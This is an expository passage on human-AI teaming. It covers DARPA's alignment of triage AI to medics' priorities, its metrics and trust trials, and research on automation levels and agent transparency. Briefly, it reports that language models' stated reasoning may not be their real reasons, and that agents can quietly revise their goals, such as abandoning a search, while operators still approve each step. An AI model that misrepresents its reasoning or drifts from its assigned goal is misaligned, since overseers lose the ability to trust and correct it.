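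One answer reveals little, so the medic faces a series of such cases. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. They used about 12 per attribute in one trial and six in the next. Suppose that a medic would make the high-scoring choice 70% of the time. The standard error of an estimate from *n* choices is

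√(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*)

which is about 19 percentage points for six choices and 7 for forty. With six, the medic could easily look indifferent or almost fanatical. The researchers partly made up for this by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger group who had done more tests.

### Steering a language model

In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) steered models with written prompts. They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", which is similar to merit focus. For each attribute, one prompt described a decision-maker who scores high and another described one who scores low. Chen and colleagues tested DecisionFlow on the same triage data.

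To aim for a high score, the program asks the model five times with the "high" prompt and five times with the "low" one. It adds a point to an option for each "high" answer and subtracts a point for each "low" answer. Take a case from Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, in which a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief has the worse injuries. With invented votes and a target of high moral desert, the count might be:

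| | "High" prompt | "Low" prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief first | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Treat the other person first | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The program treats the other person first, even though the model preferred the thief under both prompts. This happens because the subtraction cancels the model's general leaning and keeps only the effect of the instructions. But here the model leaned towards the thief, who had the worse injuries, and a medic would want to keep that leaning.

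The table shows how often Llama 2 13B, the best of the four models tested, chose the option that fitted the target:

| Method | High target | Low target |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| One prompt | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Five answers to the matching prompt | 79.5% | 75.8% |
| Five answers to each prompt, with subtraction | 83.0% | 86.4% |

Running the matching prompt more times did not help, so the improvement came from the subtraction. These models are old. *ALIGN* tested newer ones on the same scenarios with a single prompt, and they averaged between 66% and 75%. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than one with 7 billion. Both tests are small, with only three scenarios for one of the attributes. The researchers who wrote the scenarios also labelled the answers, so a high score shows that a model can match their labels, not that it would choose as a real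 medic does.

The model's explanations also change with the setting. In one scenario, an ambulance crew has loaded an armed robber and then learns that the clerk he shot is just as badly hurt. When the model was steered towards continuing care for existing patients, it kept the robber aboard, and its explanation was that judging a patient's worthiness was inappropriate. Steering it towards moral desert is meant to make it judge worthiness. A medic reading either explanation might take it for a principle, though it came from a setting someone had chosen.

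### Choosing the nearest option

Adams and colleagues separated scoring the options from choosing between them. Their model scores each option from 0 to 100 on an attribute, guided by a few worked examples, and a program then uses simple arithmetic to pick the option with the score nearest the target. If treating one patient scores 100 for favouring one's own side and treating the other scores 0, a target of 90 selects the first and a target of 20 selects the second. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) points out that the model needs to score the options only once, after which the program can match them to anyone's target.

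To measure alignment, Adams and colleagues compare the average value of the machine's choices with the target. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

alignment = 1 − |average value of choices − target|

The score compares a machine's average choice with its target, so a machine with a target of 0.9 whose choices average 0.7 scores 0.8. Steering improved the average score by 31%. However, the score doesn't measure how much individual choices vary. If the target is 0.5, a machine that alternates between total favouritism and none gets the same perfect score as one that is always moderate.

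Cohn and colleagues avoid this by turning each person's answers into a smooth probability curve and comparing whole curves. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is easiest to see with separate categories. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average, it equals

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a medic favours her own unit in 80% of cases and a machine does so in 20%. The divergence is only 0.28, and subtracting it from 1 gives an alignment of 0.72, which sounds like close agreement even though the two have opposite habits. Alignment scores are useful for ranking machines, but they don't measure the percentage of decisions that a person and a machine share.

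### What 64 military medics preferred

McVay works for CACI, the company that DARPA (2023) put in charge of evaluating the programme. Kitware, which built some of the software, had a separate role, but two of its researchers co-wrote the presentation. The evaluators recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64.

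Each participant answered probes, and the evaluators then picked the machine settings that best and worst matched the participant's profile. Participants saw decisions made under each setting and by an unsteered baseline. They rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and had to choose which one they would delegate to.

Alignment predicted trust only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the machines matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several, so alignment was associated with about 5% of the variation in trust. If both measures follow a bell curve, the better aligned of two randomly chosen decision-makers gets the higher trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Including the worst-matched machine probably made the correlation larger than it would be among machines that differ less. DARPA's original goals were correlations of 0.3 and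 then 0.5, on a slightly different measure.

Participants picked the aligned machine over the baseline 85% of the time, which matches DARPA's goal for the second phase.

These results are compatible, because people differ in how generously they rate everything. Suppose three medics rate the baseline machine 2, 4 and 6 out of 7, and each rates the aligned machine one point higher. All of them prefer the aligned machine, yet the correlation between alignment and trust is only about 0.3. A forced choice removes the differences in generosity, so it is a better test of which machine people prefer. But a medic who distrusts both machines still has to pick one, so it is a worse test of whether people would delegate at all.

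The odds ratio of 2.75 means that each one-unit increase in alignment multiplies the odds of a medic picking the aligned machine by 2.75. For a medic who was equally likely to pick either machine, this raises the chance of picking the aligned one from 50% to about 73%. McVay and colleagues don't say how large a unit is, so the figure shows the direction of the effect better than its practical size.

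Earlier results were less consistent. In a trial with 32 medics, nurses, doctors and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. They then redesigned the scenarios and added estimates of each injury's severity. Alignment now predicted trust for the priority on saving the most lives, but not for the priority on patients' later quality of life. When they rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted trust for both. The new method may well be better, but because they chose it after a disappointing result, it needs to be tested on new people. McVay's evaluation is stronger evidence that some effect exists, though it used different attributes.

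### Virtual reality and the British trials

Because answering a written question is much easier than treating casualties under fire, McVay and colleagues checked whether people's profiles predicted what they did in virtual reality, where they could move around and choose whom to approach. They report effects on the order of treatment, evacuation decisions, the tags given to patients, how close people went to patients and responses to a threat, but give no effect sizes. This check supports the claim that the probes measure something stable about a medic, but it didn't test whether medics trust an aligned machine more in a realistic setting.

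Britain ran its own trials in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Participants answered questions at a desktop and then worked in virtual reality, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. They reviewed decisions by a "medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with theirs, and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Analysis was still under way in April 2026, according to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*.

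Hiding that the system is an AI makes sense for isolating the effect of shared priorities. But medics who use such a system will know it is an AI, and the earlier experiment with a supposed AI teammate suggests that the label alone can change how people behave.

### Does agreement show that the machine is right?

People may simply like decisions that resemble their own. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) ran a triage experiment with 263 civilians without medical training. When a decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant in a similar case, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The correlation between agreement and trust was .15 among participants recruited on Reddit and .22 among those from a paid online panel. The panel's correlation matches the one for military medics.

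The two studies measured alignment differently, so the match between their results may be a coincidence. But the civilians lacked the medical expertise to recognise good triage. If agreement raises trust about as much in people who can't judge the decisions as in people who can, the medics' trust is weak evidence that the decisions were good.

Shared priorities also don't guarantee that the machine has its facts right. Even a machine that shares all of a medic's priorities can miss internal bleeding. DARPA deliberately excluded research on sensing from the programme, so the software received descriptions of the patients and didn't have to examine them. This let researchers study priorities separately, but a medic might also come to trust the software to examine patients, which nobody had tested.

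Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) calls trust "the central metric" of the second phase, but more trust is an improvement only when the machine is right. Researchers could test whether alignment makes medics less careful by planting clear medical mistakes in the decisions of aligned and misaligned machines, then checking whether medics overlook more of the aligned machine's mistakes.

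### Where the law already has an answer

A medic isn't entitled to act on some of the measured priorities. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross explicitly rules out nationality as a reason.

One of Adams and colleagues' examples conflicts with this rule. A soldier from the medic's own unit has substantial internal injuries, and an enemy has a severe puncture wound in the thigh. The rules of engagement require the medic to treat Americans and others neutrally. The baseline treats the enemy first and cites the rules. The aligned machine, with its target for favouring its own side set to 90, treats the soldier because he belongs to the unit, and the scoring method counts this as a success. The soldier may be the more urgent case, but the calculation that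 selected him does not include urgency.

Merit focus causes the same problem when a medic treats a lightly wounded victim before a dying attacker. The British trials reduced the conflict over affiliation by giving the patients comparable injuries, so that neither was the more urgent case. But the Convention forbids adverse distinctions between the wounded, and a machine that always broke ties in favour of its own side would still be making one.

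The programme's defenders can reply that measuring a bias is different from approving of it. A commander who knows that a medic strongly favours her own unit can decide not to copy that part of her profile. Personal safety and search-or-stay are easier to defend as adjustable settings, because good medics can reasonably differ about how much danger to accept or when to look for more casualties.

Cohn and colleagues accept that copying a person can amplify bias, for example against patients with severe disabilities, and say that personal settings should add to medical doctrine without overriding it. An engineer could have the program discard every option that breaks the rules before it applies anyone's priorities. Similarly, the search aircraft's commander could adjust how readily the aircraft leaves the search, but not the rule that it always reports a threat to the column.

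Such a filter depends on the accuracy of the machine's medical judgement. If the software can't determine which of two patients is closer to death, it will treat them as tied and use the personal setting to choose between them. This will happen more often when the software has less information about the injuries.

### From casualties to computer networks

The second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber defence, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. The competing priorities there are keeping data secret (confidentiality), keeping it accurate (integrity) and keeping systems running (availability). If an intruder reaches a hospital's records, disconnecting the server may protect patients' privacy but leave doctors without access to the records. Kitware's software now also predicts how relevant each priority is in each case, since a setting for secrecy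 shouldn't matter much when the data is already public.

Adjustable priorities may suit this work better than they suit triage. A hospital and a spy agency can legitimately want different things from the same software, within the limits of privacy law. Investigators can also often find out afterwards whether an intruder stole or altered anything, and how long the doctors went without their notes. Researchers could therefore check whether the machines people preferred also did the least damage, judged by the organisation's own priorities.

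## Should the machine copy the person or do a different part of the work?

DARPA's triage software copies a medic's priorities so that it can decide in her place. Much of cognitive systems engineering has a different aim. Hollnagel and Woods treated the person and the machine as one system, and a system that already includes a skilled operator may gain little from a machine that imitates her and more from one that handles the tasks she is bad at. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, notes that people find it very hard to concentrate on a monitoring task for more than 20 to 30 minutes, so the search aircraft could watch the empty slopes while its operator thinks about the truck.

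### Who does which part?

The oldest way to divide work between people and machines is to list what each does better. Paul Fitts and colleagues wrote such a list in 1951, as part of a US committee preparing for a national air traffic control system. They wrote that machines are better at tasks such as fast, consistent repetition, and people are better at tasks such as coping with variation. Engineers call these lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

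Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a finer scheme with four stages. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, on a scale from 1 (the computer gives no help) to 10 (the computer decides everything and ignores the person). For the search aircraft, the settings might be:

| Stage | In the search case | Who does it |
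|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Pointing the camera and picking out moving objects | The aircraft |
| Analysing information | Estimating what the vehicle is and when it will reach the bridge | The aircraft, with the picture on the operator's screen |
| Choosing an action | Keep searching, look closer, follow or warn | The aircraft suggests and the operator approves |
| Carrying it out | Flying the turn, sending the message | The aircraft |

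One step on the scale can matter a great deal. At level 5 the computer acts on its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless she vetoes it in time. If the radio link drops, a level 5 aircraft keeps searching and a level 6 aircraft leaves to follow the truck. Continuing the search is better for the pilot, but following the truck may be better for the column.

Parasuraman and colleagues used the four stages to decide how much to automate. The stages look much like the human sequence of seeing, understanding, choosing and acting, but the scheme doesn't require the machine to carry them out as a person would.

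Cummings divided the work between people and machines by the type of thinking it requires. She added expertise as a level above Rasmussen's skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, and argued that people should contribute more as uncertainty grows.

| Behaviour | Cummings's advice | In the search case |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable | Holding height and speed in gusts |
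| Rule | A possible candidate, if the rules are well tested | Climbing when the radio link drops |
| Knowledge | The machine organises and filters the data | Working out what the truck might be |
| Expertise | The person reasons, with the machine as a teammate | Deciding whether to leave the pilot when reports conflict |

Cummings's best example is the airliner that lost power in both engines over New York in 2009. The captain decided to land on the Hudson River, while the flight computer worked out the ideal gliding speed and adjusted the aircraft to hold it. She also cites a search task in which one person controlled several robots. Coaching a highly automated system improved the results by up to 50% compared with leaving it alone.

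Her account of what computers can't do is now partly out of date. She wrote that they could not yet do knowledge-based reasoning, and illustrated the state of machine learning with a program that recognised cats with 15.8% accuracy. Planning is knowledge-based work, and in the Air Force's third DASH trial the best AI tools produced viable plans about twice as often as people did. Her warning about sensors has held up better. Even a simple task is a poor candidate for automation if the machine can't detect what is happening. If an aircraft's camera ices over, for example, better planning software doesn't help.

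Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to dividing work by substitution. They argued that when a machine takes over a step, it changes the steps left to people, who have to adapt their skills and routines. If the aircraft starts identifying vehicles, the operator has to judge when to believe its labels, and she gets less practice at reading blurred pictures. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described this problem in industrial plants, where designers automated the routine work and left operators responsible for abnormal conditions. These are the hardest conditions to handle, and an operator who no longer does the routine work is less prepared for them.

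Parasuraman and colleagues accepted much of this. They wrote that automation changes what people do and can create new demands for coordination, and they judged each design by its effects on workload, awareness, complacency and skill. So the objection weakens the simple lists more than it weakens their scheme. The objection is also a problem for Cummings's scheme. She writes that a pilot becomes an expert by dealing with many failures under varied conditions. If machines handle most failures, fewer people will acquire the expertise her scheme relies on.

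### When the automation breaks down

Some researchers think that more automation helps while it works but does more harm when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control.

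Because the experiments had measured different things, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, by amount of automation and by result. They counted automation of a later stage as more automation. They then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if they are opposite.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
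| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The stage being automated also seemed to matter. In six of the experiments, the additional automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions, and the average for performance after a breakdown in those six was −0.90. The researchers suggest that people stay aware of a situation by making choices about it. This would favour letting the aircraft identify the truck while the operator decides what to do.

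The −0.90 is limited evidence for that conclusion. It appears to come from only two of the six experiments, with scores of −0.82 and −1, because the others did not measure how people coped with a complete breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Tau also does not reflect the size of an effect, so a short delay and a crash could count equally.

Professionals may cope better than novices when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and the expected harm to their performance after a failure did not appear. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, partly because of the type of automation it used and how it measured awareness. In a separate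 exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and doubted that experiments can predict performance in them. The lumberjack effect therefore has reasonable support for novices on fairly simple tasks but is uncertain for trained crews.

Reliability can make the problem worse. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, describes an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation leaves its supervisors less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. A better machine could then make the whole system worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the aircraft's software saves 2 minutes whenever it works and costs 30 minutes whenever it fails. If it fails 5% of the time, the average saving is

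0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.4 minutes

Engineers then reduce the failure rate to 3%. The operator starts paying less attention, so each failure now costs 90 minutes, and the average becomes

0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 90 ≈ −0.8 minutes

To break even, the engineers would have to bring the failure rate down to about 2.2%.

### Are two heads better than one?

Machines more often give a wrong answer than break down completely, and the operator then has to notice the mistake. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They measured the differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

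*g* = (average score together − average score alone) / standard deviation

Combinations of a person and a machine did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The second comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because chance is likely to have raised the higher of two measured scores. But if the person and machine actually performed equally well and each condition had 50 people, chance would account for only about 0.08 of the difference.

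The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a study that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
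| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at knowing when to overrule the machine. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that the operator and the aircraft each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a truck is armed, and that their mistakes are independent. They are both right in 64% of cases, both wrong in 4%, and disagree in the other 32%. If the operator sides with the right answer in a share *r* of the disagreements, their joint accuracy is

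0.64 + 0.32*r*

If she picks at random, *r* is 0.5 and the accuracy is 80%, so the second opinion hasn't improved it. If she picks correctly three times out of four, the accuracy is 88%.

As with the intelligence analyst's copy earlier, a machine that shared all the operator's mistakes would be a poor second opinion, and even a partial overlap is costly. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) represents this overlap as a correlation between errors, ρ. If each is wrong 20% of the time, they are both wrong with probability

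0.04 + 0.16ρ

If the person and the machine are each wrong in 20% of cases and the correlation between their mistakes (ρ) is 0.9, both are wrong in 18.4% of cases and they disagree in only 3.2%. Even an operator who settled every disagreement correctly would be right in only 81.6% of cases, compared with 96% if the mistakes were independent.

These experiments mostly tested second opinions. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and in most decision tasks both worked through the whole problem. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task in advance. On average, those combinations did better than either the person or the machine alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The 2024 analysis is therefore good evidence against routinely adding a human check to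 a machine that already outperforms the person, but it provides only weak evidence about dividing the work.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since pooled 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Again, combinations of people and AI beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, from the 171 results that allowed this comparison). If scores follow a bell curve, −0.35 means that a randomly chosen score from a combination beats one from the better solo performer about 40% of the time.

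In the newer analysis, combinations in which people and AI handled different sub-tasks did better on both comparisons. This is encouraging for cognitive engineers, but the researchers call the finding exploratory. Tasks that are easy to divide may suit combinations for other reasons, and only an experiment that divides the same task in different ways could show whether the division itself helps.

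Some combinations of person and machine beat both partners without a strict division of labour. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model each made stock decisions with help from a conventional algorithm. When people also had the language model's help, their average score was 0.534, about 10% higher than the 0.484 of the better of those two arrangements. The test covered only three stock problems, but it shows that the pooled average doesn't hold for every combination.

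### Explaining a decision in human terms

To choose well between her own judgement and the machine's, the operator needs to know what the machine's answer is based on. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed a model of what an agent should show, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* describes the levels, which for the search aircraft might produce these messages:

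- Level 1, its current actions and plans: "Turning north for a closer look at the vehicle, to protect the column."
- Level 2, its reasoning: "It could be a farm truck or a rocket launcher. The load should be visible from the north."
- Level 3, its predictions: "In position in four minutes, with a 60% chance of identifying it. Cloud could lower that."

The third level includes the chance of success and any uncertainty in the predictions, according to Military Embedded Systems.

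Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model on people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Someone who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time.

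As the agent showed more, people trusted it more and also became better at accepting its good recommendations and rejecting its bad ones, which is a better result than a rise in trust alone. Their workload and response times did not increase. But the operators could find the agent's mistakes by comparing its reasoning with information they had. An operator who sees only the same painted red cross as the aircraft could not make this comparison.

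Showing uncertainty has had less consistent effects. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding uncertainty to the display did not increase trust any further. An operator who learns that the aircraft is unsure should sometimes trust it less, so this result is not necessarily a failure. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), people seemed to find a display harder to use when it showed uncertainty, but they performed better. A designer who only asked operators which display they preferred might therefore remove information that helps them perform well.

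Showing people more of an agent's reasoning isn't always better either. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that people who knew little about their surroundings were less complacent when they saw some of the agent's reasoning, but became complacent again when ambiguous information was added. In the 2024 pooled analysis, explanations made no significant difference, while in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

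None of these results requires the agent to reason in human steps. An aircraft that compares a million flight paths can take its level 1 message from the path it chose and its level 3 message from that path's predicted outcome. Engineers can check the predictions by counting how often outcomes given a 60% chance actually happen. Level 2, which covers the agent's reasons, is harder because a plausible reason may not be the real one, as tests of language models' written reasoning have shown. But the software could find real reasons by experiment. It could repeat the comparison with a full fuel tank and report that fuel was decisive if a different path came out best. An operator would understand that explanation even though people don't plan by comparing a million paths.

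### Taking over without warning

A supervisor may not have time to read an explanation. The software in Uber's test car detected the coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even with a few minutes to spare, an operator who suddenly has to fly the search aircraft needs to know which slopes it has covered, what it was doing and why. An agent that works through goals and subgoals, as TacAir-Soar did, already has much of this as a list, whereas a learned network may hold it only as thousands of numbers. This is a serious argument for human-like design because it applies when the operator can no longer rely on the machine for an explanation.

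The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of American experts, supports part of it. The committee wants people and AI systems to keep consistent pictures of the task, their surroundings and each other. It expects frequent mismatches, since machines have different sensors from people and probably interpret what they detect differently. Endsley also calls for shared awareness and for computational models of situation awareness and decision making. However, the committee's main remedies are better displays, communication and training, and it leaves open how much awareness people and machines need to share.

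The operator and the aircraft may not need to share much awareness of the situation. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, prefer compatible awareness to identical awareness. The aircraft could monitor its engine while the operator follows the column's orders, as long as each passes on what the other needs. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* warns that people can lose real oversight of agents even while sharing awareness with them, because agents may revise their plans and goals as they go. An operator might understand and approve every turn the aircraft makes without noticing that it has stopped looking for the pilot. The paper supports this warning with a theoretical argument but no experiment.

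If two machines behave identically and show a supervisor identical displays, she can't tell which one reasons like a person, so the difference can't help her take over. Human-like reasoning can therefore help her only by making accurate displays easier to produce or by making the machine's failures easier to handle. Engineers can get the first benefit in other ways, for example by having a separate program list the slopes that a learned policy has searched, though they would have to keep the list accurate.

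The second benefit is harder to replace, and the evidence for it is thin. The drone experiments with a failing synthetic pilot had no human pilot for comparison. A useful experiment would give supervisors two machines with the same displays and error rate, one that makes mistakes typical of people and one that makes unfamiliar mistakes. It would then measure how long supervisors take to step in. They might anticipate the humanlike mistakes because they know them well, or miss them because they would have made the same ones.
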